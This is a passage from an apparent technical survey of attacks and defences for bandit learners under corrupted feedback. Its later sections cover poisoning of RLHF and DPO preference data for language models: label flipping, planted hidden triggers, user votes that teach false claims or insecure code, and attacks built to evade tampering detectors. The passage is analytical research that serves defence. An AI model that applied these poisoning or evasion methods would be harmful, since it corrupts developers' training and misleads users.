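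The attacker's access determines which setting is realistic. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that repeatedly runs searches that trigger an advertisement but never clicks on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. The bot must search before the site chooses an advertisement, so it uses up a visit whichever one appears. An intruder who edits records on their way to the learner can read each choice first and change only the records he needs to.

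### Copies of the learner that run at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues started from active arm elimination, a rule in which the learner plays all remaining arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops the lower arm for good. An attacker who falsifies the feedback from the first few plays, on the order of $\ln T$ of them, can make the learner drop the best arm.

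If the learner knows a limit $C$ on the total alteration, it can widen its confidence intervals. An attacker can shift an arm's average over $n$ plays by at most $C/n$, so the learner adds $C/n$ to the usual width. It then keeps the best arm with high probability, but takes longer to drop the bad ones, whether or not anyone attacks.

To avoid most of this delay, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the rule. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals and makes most of the choices. The slow copy makes each choice with probability $1/C$. The attacker cannot predict which rounds will go to the slow copy, so alterations totalling only about 1 reach it on average. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

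A learner that does not know $C$ runs about $\log_2 T$ copies, and copy $\ell$ makes the choice with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The tenth copy acts in about one round in 1,024, so an attacker who alters 1,000 rounds affects it about once. Because it acts so rarely, it also learns slowly. If two articles have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and the site gets ten million visitors, the tenth copy needs about six million of them to tell the articles apart using the intervals from the proof. Until then, the proof has to allow for mistakes by the faster copies.

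The resulting regret is at most of order

$$\sum_i\frac{KC\ln(KT/\delta)+\ln T}{\Delta_i}\,\ln(KT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the sum runs over the arms that are worse than the best one. When nobody attacks, this is worse than UCB's bound by a logarithmic factor, about 14 for a million rounds if one ignores constants.

No learner can avoid a loss of order $C$. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the attacker can make them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can then only guess which arm is better, so it loses about $C/2$ in those rounds.

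### Giving bad arms another chance

In the bound of Lykouris and colleagues, $C$ multiplies the usual regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler learner for which the alteration only adds to it. They call it BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm, and it works in epochs of growing length:

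1. At the start, it assumes that every arm trails the best one by a gap of 1.
2. In each epoch, it draws arms at random so that an arm with estimated gap $\hat\Delta_i$ gets about $\lambda/\hat\Delta_i^2$ plays, where $\lambda$ is a large constant.
3. At the end of the epoch, it estimates the gaps again, using only the rewards from that epoch. After epoch $m$ it sets every estimate to at least $2^{-m}$.

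An arm that looks very bad still gets about $\lambda$ plays in the next epoch, so it can recover. False rewards affect later epochs only through the estimated gaps, and in the proof their influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch. The regret is at most of order

$$KC+\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}\ln\left(\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}\right).$$

For ten arms with gaps of 0.1 and $C = 100$, the part of the regret bound that depends on $C$ falls from about 90,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

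BARBAR can still choose the worse option often when nobody attacks. Given two articles with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the value of $\lambda$ from the proof (about 9,000 in this case), it would show the worse article to about 385,000 of a million visitors, compared with fewer than 2,800 for UCB1. A practical version would need a much smaller $\lambda$, for which the proof gives no guarantee.

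Other papers study the same setting for learners that compare arms in pairs and for learners that cooperate with other learners. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) studies it for learners that show users a ranked list.

These guarantees hold only against an attacker who commits to his alterations before the learner's random draw. In the learner with many copies, once the fast copies have dropped the better arm, only the slower ones still play it. An attacker who sees each choice before altering the feedback can alter exactly those plays, so random selection no longer protects the slower copies.

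### An attacker who waits for the choice

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wang and colleagues presented learners for this stronger attacker in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Their basic method, SE-WR, is the first idea of Lykouris and colleagues, active arm elimination with widened intervals. It makes no random choices, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting to see them. The learner drops arm $i$ when

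$$\hat\mu_i<\max_j\hat\mu_j-2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{N_i}}+\frac{C}{N_i}\right).$$

The extra term $C/N_i$ delays this until the learner has played the arm on the order of $C/\Delta_i$ times. Each of those plays loses $\Delta_i$, so the delay costs about $C$ per arm whatever the gap is. The total regret is at most of order

$$\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}+KC.$$

Wang and colleagues present the second term as an improvement on the 2018 analysis, which had $C/\Delta_i$ for each arm. Lykouris and colleagues had already remarked that the gap $\Delta_i$ could be removed from this term, but did not write out the proof.

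The table shows the rule applied to two articles with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, for a million visitors and a failure probability of 5 percent. It ignores random variation.

| Alteration the learner allows for | False records | Showings of the worse article | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,800 | 360 |
| 1,000 | none | 15,300 | 3,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 21,200 | 4,200 |

Most of the loss in the last row comes from the precaution, and the site loses those clicks even when nobody attacks. The protection also ends abruptly above its limit. Suppose the attacker can falsify about 2,900 records. He turns every response to the better article into a non-click and every response to the worse one into a click, until the site has shown each about 2,400 times. The learner then permanently drops the better article, and the site loses nearly 200,000 clicks.

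No learner can keep its loss much below $KC$ against an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. Suppose one of $K$ arms gives a small reward $\epsilon$ and the rest give nothing. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker reports 0, which uses $\epsilon$ of his budget $C$, so he can hide the arm for $C/\epsilon$ plays. In the first $KC/(2\epsilon)$ rounds, the learner can play at most half of the arms $C/\epsilon$ times each. If the good arm is among the others, the learner has not found it and has lost about $\epsilon$ in nearly every round, for a total of order $KC$. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who commits before the learner draws an arm can add only order $C$ to the loss when the learner knows $C$.

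### When the learner does not know the limit

An operator rarely knows how much an attacker can alter, but can use SE-WR with a fixed allowance of $\sqrt{T/K}$, which is 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ if the alterations stay within this allowance, but can grow in proportion to $T$ if they exceed it.

Wang and colleagues offer two smoother methods. The first, PE-WR, works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It halves the alteration it allows for from phase to phase, once the allowance has come down to its cap of $\sqrt{T/K}$. At some point the allowance falls below the true total $C$, and the attacker may get the best arm dropped. He can only do so if another arm looks better, and in a phase of length $L$ his alterations can make an arm look better by at most about $KC/L$. The arm that takes over is therefore not much worse than the best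 one. The rest of the run is at most about $C$ times as long as that phase, because the allowance needs about $\log_2 C$ further halvings to reach 1 and the phases double each time. The loss is therefore of order $KC^2$, and the whole regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT}+KC^2,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The square fits the limit that Wang and colleagues had derived for every learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ in normal operation.

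The second method, MS-SE-WR, runs a copy of a modified SE-WR for each allowance of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses another bandit algorithm to choose among the copies. If that algorithm is Exp3.P, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$. This bound becomes a vanishing share of the rounds in long runs if $C$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, while PE-WR's does so only if $C$ grows more slowly than about $\sqrt T$. The drawback is that MS-SE-WR's bound is still of order $T^{2/3}$ when there is almost no alteration. For ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, PE-WR's bound reaches the number of rounds when $C$ is about 316, and MS-SE-WR's when $C$ is about 1,000.

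Both methods give up the logarithmic regret of ordinary learners. If a run of a million rounds becomes a hundred times longer, $\sqrt T$ grows tenfold, but $\ln T$ grows by only about a third. Against the same attacker, Zuo's smoothed responses permanently lose a fixed share of the reward.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their learners on ten arms with click rates from 0.45 to 0.9, in ten runs of 200,000 rounds each. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, with a limit on total alterations of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. When the learners were given this limit, UCB, ordinary elimination and the two-copy learner of Lykouris and colleagues did poorly under attack, while the regret of SE-WR and its variants grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

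Among learners that did not know the limit, the many-copy learner of 2018 coped when nobody attacked, did poorly at an attack level of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. At 9,000, only the versions of MS-SE-WR still had regret that grew more slowly than the number of rounds. When nobody attacked, PE-WR did better than SE-WR with the fixed allowance, which supports the use of phases.

These results are better than the theory guarantees. With ten arms, $KC$ is 90,000 at the largest attack, which is as much as a learner would lose by playing the worst arm in every round. The bounds for an unknown limit exceed the number of rounds in all three attacks. A likely reason for the good results is that Jun and colleagues designed the attack for UCB. The experiments do not include an attacker who adapts to SE-WR or MS-SE-WR.

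When nobody attacked, the variants of SE-WR that stop dropping arms early had the highest regret in the known-limit group. They stop while a few slightly worse arms are left, then play all the remaining arms equally to the end.

### Looking for a change in the rewards

A learner can also keep its ordinary rule and watch for signs of tampering. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the fact that an arm's rewards all come from one distribution if nobody alters them. After each play, the learner computes an interval that extends $\beta(n)$ on either side of the arm's average reward, where $n$ is the number of plays and $\beta$ is the allowance for chance from the 2018 attacks. If nobody has interfered, all these intervals contain the arm's true mean with high probability. The learner raises an alarm when the intervals for some arm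 no longer have a point in common. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$, and the test does not change how the learner explores, so it adds almost no regret when nobody attacks.

With ten arms, noise of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, an arm whose first reward is 0.9 should have a mean between 0.54 and 1.26. If an attacker has pushed the arm's average down to 0.2 by the hundredth play, the new interval is 0.14 to 0.26, which does not overlap the first.

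The attacks on UCB by Jun and colleagues leave such traces because the attacker lets the first rewards through unchanged and then forces the averages down. In simulations with ten and thirty arms, the test detected this attack with high probability, and early enough that the learner had played the target in only a small part of the run.

An attacker who knows about the test can limit himself. The three authors designed an attack that treats the first arm the learner plays differently from the rest:

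1. He lets the first reward $r_1$ through. After that, he holds this arm's average at $r_1-\beta(1)-\beta(n)$, the lowest value that does not set off the alarm.
2. For every other rival, he makes the first reward very low and then subtracts the same amount from all later ones. The rewards still vary as before around a lower mean, so the test finds no change.

As the learner plays the first arm more often, $\beta(n)$ shrinks and the arm's average rises towards $r_1-\beta(1)$, which is 0.54 in the example. If the target's true mean is above this value, the attack succeeds against UCB and epsilon-greedy with high probability, and the total change to the rewards is of order $\ln T$. If the mean is below it, any undetected attack fails with high probability. The attacker could also lower the first reward, but in round 1 he has seen no rewards from the target and may not know how far to lower it.

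Randomised learners can be more vulnerable. The same paper constructs one that has good regret, but a stealthy attack on it almost always succeeds, whatever the first reward is.

The test offers much less protection on a site that records clicks. An attacker can report 0 for every rival article from its first showing, as in the simple attack by Rangi and colleagues, which keeps each rival's average at 0. The test detects changes within an article's record, so it misses this attack. An operator could still notice that most articles have no recorded clicks, but that would take a different check.

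The paper also leaves open what a learner should do after an alarm. It suggests, for example, restarting the estimates, which would help if the attacker had stopped. Otherwise, he could restart the attack too.

### Checking some rewards at the source

The defences described so far limit the damage only if the total amount by which the attacker alters feedback is limited or the alterations leave a trace. Rangi and colleagues showed that a learner needs neither condition if it can obtain some true rewards, for instance through a secure connection or an audit. Each check costs money, so it matters how many the learner needs.

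They proved that an expected number of checks of order $\ln T$ restores logarithmic regret no matter how much the attacker alters, and that no learner with the best rate of regret can use fewer. One of their methods, Secure-ETC, explores with checked rewards until it has found the best arm, then plays only that arm and ignores further rewards, so false ones have no effect. For two articles with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and a million visitors, a few thousand checks should be enough, judging by how often UCB1 has to explore.

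If two arms are almost equally good, Secure-ETC may still be exploring when the run ends. A second method, Secure-UCB, avoids this and needs the same number of checks up to a constant factor.

A fixed cap on the number of checks weakens the result. If the cap $B$ is a vanishing share of the rounds, no learner can fully recover from an attacker with unlimited alterations. With a cap, Rangi and colleagues combine checks with BARBAR, and the regret is then of order

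$$\min\left(C,\frac{T}{\sqrt B}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the second term is 10,000, and alterations beyond that amount add little to the bound. This guarantee covers only an attacker who commits before the draw. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a capped number of checks can help against one who acts afterwards.

Checking rewards with a trusted source stops an intruder who changes them on their way to the learner. An attacker could still use fake accounts to produce clicks, because the source would confirm that those clicks took place.

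### Linear bandits and reinforcement learning

Widened intervals also work when arms share features. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* considers an attacker who knows the true weights and sees the chosen arm and the noise before altering the reward. Its learner for an unknown attack limit drops arms in phases, as PE-WR does. According to Wang and colleagues, when this learner is applied to an ordinary bandit with $K$ separate arms, its guaranteed limit on damage generally grows with $K^2C^2$, compared with $KC^2$ for PE-WR. The learner protects against false rewards but not false descriptions of visitors. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* addresses both kinds of attack, but AdvBandit still succeeded against its learner 58 percent of the time on Yelp reviews.

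In reinforcement learning, the modified LSVI-UCB that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues analysed resists every attack that alters rewards by a small total amount, if no permitted false rewards can make the target policy best. In other problems, such an attack can still succeed. The limit for ordinary bandits also applies to reinforcement learning, because a bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. An agent whose guarantee covers such problems cannot keep the damage below order $KC$ when the attacker sees each action before altering its reward.

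## Since 2023: people's ratings and the training of language models

Developers who train a language model on people's opinions of its answers collect those opinions from many raters and users. They do not know most of these people, and some may lie. The operator of a news site can check whether a click took place, but developers have no such record for checking an opinion.

### How ratings train a model

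A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability and draws its answer at random. Developers first train it on large amounts of text. They then adjust its probabilities through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model samples several answers to a prompt.
2. People compare two answers at a time and mark the better one.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people preferred.
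4. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, the reference model.

Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A comparison therefore gives information only about the difference between two rewards. If the strength of the penalty is $\beta$, the best policy for prompt $x$ gives answer $y$ the probability

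$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a true answer 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the true answer wins 80 percent of comparisons, its probability rises to 97 percent. If lying raters make the false answer win 80 percent instead, the true answer still has a probability of 69 percent.

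Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons without a reward model. Other methods use single votes for or against an answer.

Sampling serves as exploration, because people can rate only the answers that the model produces. A model that influenced which answers it sampled during training could therefore influence what it learned. Some developers collect ratings on new answers as the model changes. Offline training uses a fixed dataset instead, so it involves no exploration.

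### Raters who reverse their judgements

Research on false ratings of language models began before the theory. *RLHFPoison*, which first appeared in 2023, describes a method for choosing which comparisons a malicious rater should reverse. Models trained on the reversed comparisons wrote longer answers, which took more computation, and their safety training remained intact. In another test, models wrote longer answers when a question contained a trigger word.

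Later experiments needed few false labels. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted hidden triggers in models trained with DPO by falsifying 0.5 percent of the preference data, and Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can change the label but not the prompt or the answers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a dishonest training platform, which can search a customer's dataset for examples on a chosen topic and flip their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

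### Votes from an ordinary user

An ordinary chatbot user can write prompts and vote on the answers, but the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a user could teach a model false claims. Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 10 percent of these, and the rest represented ordinary feedback.

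A vote can only strengthen an answer that the model gives, so the attacker chose prompts that made the false answer reasonably likely and voted for it when it appeared. An attacker in a bandit problem has to wait for the learner to try an arm, but this one can influence what the model tries as well as the feedback it receives.

The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer when his special prompts were absent.

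| What the attacker wanted | Choice between two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented creature | 65%, up from 5% | The model returned to its usual answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | The model returned to its usual answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

A model guessing between two answers would pick the false one half the time, so the 53 percent for insecure code may mean only that the model had lost its preference for the secure version. The same goes for the 51 percent reached by a simpler version of the attack on the invented creature. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

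For the financial news, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share of all ratings. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't correct it.

The effect on open questions was much weaker, except for code. Even with 5,000 false ratings in a dataset of 10,000, the model gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. The attack was also far less effective under DPO, with reported rates of 11 percent for two-way choices and 5 percent for open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to their main ones, but their figures do not support this. The abstract describes an attack by a single user, but that user would have to supply hundreds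 of votes that get past any filters the company applies. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test commercial safeguards.

### Flipping labels in a fixed dataset

In their 2026 paper on offline preference training, Yang and colleagues asked which labels an attacker should flip to produce a chosen policy with as few flips as possible. Comparison $i$ has a prompt $s_i$, two answers $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and a label $o_i$, which is $+1$ if the rater preferred $a_i$ and $-1$ otherwise. The attacker sets $x_i=1$ for each label he flips and solves

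$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\pi_{\hat\theta(x)}-\pi^\dagger\rVert_1\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $\hat\theta(x)$ are the weights that DPO learns from the altered labels. The policy is log-linear, which means an answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\psi(s,a)\cdot\theta}$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of known features.

For each comparison, DPO's loss is $-\ln\sigma(o_i\beta q_i)$, where $q_i$ measures how much more the model favours $a_i$ over $a_i'$ than the reference model does. Let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The gradient of the loss before and after a flip is

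$$-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i\beta q_i)\,\Delta\psi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad o_i\beta\,\sigma(o_i\beta q_i)\,\Delta\psi_i.$$

Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by $v_i=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the current weights are. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors $v_i$ add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the unaltered loss at the target weights.

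Suppose the only feature is whether an answer is long. The reference model writes long and short answers equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and there is no further penalty on the weights. In 100 comparisons between a long and a short answer, raters preferred the short one 70 times, so the trained model writes long answers 30 percent of the time. If an attacker wants 60 percent, the gradient at that target has size 30. Each label flipped in favour of a long answer reduces it by 1, so the attacker has to flip 30 labels.

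With a million such comparisons, the attacker would have to flip 300,000. He cannot save effort as he would against a bandit learner, because all the evidence is already in the dataset. He needs few flips only if few comparisons involve what he wants to change. If 100 of the million concerned length, 30 flips would again be enough. This is consistent with Hillel and colleagues' result on diluted ratings.

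### Finding the flips, and proving that none will do

With many features, the attacker has to find vectors that add up to a given vector, and even deciding whether a suitable set exists is computationally hard. Yang and colleagues offer two methods.

The first, BAL-A, temporarily allows any whole number of flips per label, which turns the task into a search for a nearby point on a regular grid. For each label, it adds a penalty of $M^2$ times the square of the number of flips. A large enough $M$ rules out flipping a label twice, while a small enough $M$ keeps the method from choosing too few flips. These guarantees apply to exact solutions, but the fast algorithm used in practice finds approximate ones.

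The second, BMP-A, repeatedly picks the label whose vector lines up best with what remains to be cancelled. It provably finds the right set of $K^*$ flips if the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. If they all have the same length and no approximation error is allowed, the condition is

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2K^*-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between the directions of any two vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

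The same quantity helps to show when an attack is impossible. If no vector is longer than $B$, then no set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly when

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2>B^2\bigl(K+\mu K(K-1)\bigr).$$

With ten flips, vectors of length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, an attacker cannot reach any target whose gradient is longer than 5.3. If the vectors all pointed the same way, the limit would be 10.

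In simulations with 20 labels and five true flips, BAL-A worked almost perfectly for $M$ below about 0.68, although no setting satisfied both theorems, because the one that rules out double flips requires $M$ to be at least 1.69. For BMP-A, the researchers built a set of 200 vectors with an overlap of 0.197, for which the theorem covers at most three flips. The method found every flip when there were three or fewer and became gradually less accurate as the number of flips grew.

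They also used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and turned its text into features with DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. On 50 comparisons, both methods found the same seven labels to flip. Retraining with the flipped labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean data and to within 0.012 of the target.

The researchers had chosen the seven flips first and derived the target from them, so they knew an attack was possible. The experiment shows that the methods can recover a hidden solution, but not how many flips an attacker would need to reach a target of his own choosing, or whether any number would be enough. They also did not train a full language model. In a neural network, the change in gradient from a flip depends on the current weights, so the sum of these changes that works at the target may not lead training there.

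### Adding comparisons, or removing the influential ones

An attacker who can add his own comparisons has more freedom. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many he needs. When there are no genuine comparisons in the data, the number for DPO is roughly proportional to $\lambda\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the target and reference models and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on changing the weights. Doubling the distance between the two sets of weights therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

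With genuine data, Yang and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of comparisons the attacker needs also grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. These bounds show only that this many comparisons are enough, although Yang and colleagues describe them as showing that the attacker needs that many. The corresponding lower bound for DPO falls as the genuine dataset grows and eventually gives no information.

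Designers can try to limit the damage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) gives learning methods with guarantees for datasets in which a known kind of corruption affects a fraction of the pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes removing the $K$ comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most, where $K$ is the most labels an attacker could have flipped. A flip reverses the direction of a comparison's vector, but the attacker cannot change its length. A milder version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

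The guarantee for the first method, trimming, does not show that it helps, because the paper's explicit formula never gives a smaller error limit than the one for undefended training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have vectors of length 0.2, the others have vectors of length 0.1, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. Without a defence, he can change the average gradient by at most 0.002. With trimming, the formula gives a limit of 0.004, of which 0.003 comes from discarding genuine data. The actual loss from discarding data may be much smaller, and in the experiments trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped the comparisons with the longest vectors.

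### A learner that asks for comparisons as it goes

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to the bandit attacks. The learner explores new courses of action and repeatedly asks people to compare each one with a fixed reference. It converts the share of comparisons that the new course wins into an estimated reward, which it passes to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It stops asking for comparisons once it can predict the rewards accurately enough.

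The attacker leaves comparisons alone when the learner follows the target policy. When the learner does anything else, he replaces the results with ones that fit a reward of 0. This is Rangi and colleagues' simple bandit attack, carried out through comparisons. The number of comparisons he replaces is limited, however many actions the learner takes, because the learner asks for comparisons only while it is uncertain.

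One of the theorems overstates the attacker's control. Under the theorem, a learner within $\epsilon$ of the best apparent reward departs from the target policy at most a fraction $\epsilon/H$ of the time, where $H$ is the highest possible reward. But if the target's true reward is $c$, the learner loses only $c$ each time it departs, so the fraction can be as large as $\epsilon/c$. If $c$ is 0, every policy has the same apparent reward, and the attack gives the learner no reason to choose the target.

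In a simulated grid of 121 squares, moving right earned 0.8 on average and moving down earned 0.2. Under attack, the learner settled on moving down, and the number of attacked trials grew more slowly than the total number of trials.

The same paper's defence raises every low estimate slightly, in case an attacker has lowered it. With this defence, the learner under attack chose the best action 97.72 percent of the time, the same as an ordinary learner without an attack. But the stated settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each action tested, and the attacker could alter fewer than one in a million of them.

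### Where the bandit theorems stop applying

Ma and Zhou's theorem covers every low-regret bandit learner, but none of the work on preference training proves low regret for a full language model. The usual bounds are useless here because there are too many possible answers. With a million answers, Exp3's regret bound would exceed the number of rounds for the first 96 million rounds, and a language model can write far more answers than that. It can learn something useful from a few thousand ratings only because a rating for one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The tests for linear bandits are therefore a better guide than the theorems for separate arms, since shared features can make it impossible for an attacker to force the learner to choose a given target.

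The penalty for leaving the reference model can also prevent a successful attack in the bandit sense, which requires the learner to choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the example of the true and the false answer, the model still gives the true answer half the time when the false one wins nine comparisons in ten. Like Zuo's quantal response, it never stops trying the options that look worse. As long as the model keeps giving the true answer, honest raters can keep favoring that answer, and the attacker has to keep outweighing them. But if the false answer wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits better as the difference in reward grows, and a large enough difference overcomes any fixed penalty.

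The advice to lower the rivals and leave the target alone also changes when people compare the target with a rival, because flipping a single label lowers one and raises the other. The advice still applies in the online attack of 2025 because that learner compares everything with the same reference. Theorists have long studied bandits that learn from comparisons, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) extends this work to learners that use context and receive some flipped labels. These results still concern learners that choose among known actions with a simple model of preferences.

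Updating a model in batches weakens the link between false feedback and exploration. A bandit learner can switch away from a rival option after one false reward. A language model keeps sampling from the same probabilities until its developers next train it, and by then many other people have rated its answers. Hillel and colleagues trained on one fixed log at a time, so they did not test whether a false claim would last once the model gave it to other users and those users voted on it.

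Their experiments nevertheless show that a small number of false records can have a large effect, as in bandits, though probably for a different reason. The log contained little genuine feedback on the subject, as it did for the rarer kinds of visitor in the 2018 attack on contextual bandits. The model did not stop exploring the true answer. Among the preference experiments, only the one in the grid world shows a learner that stops choosing the better action and so stops collecting the comparisons that the attacker would have to falsify.
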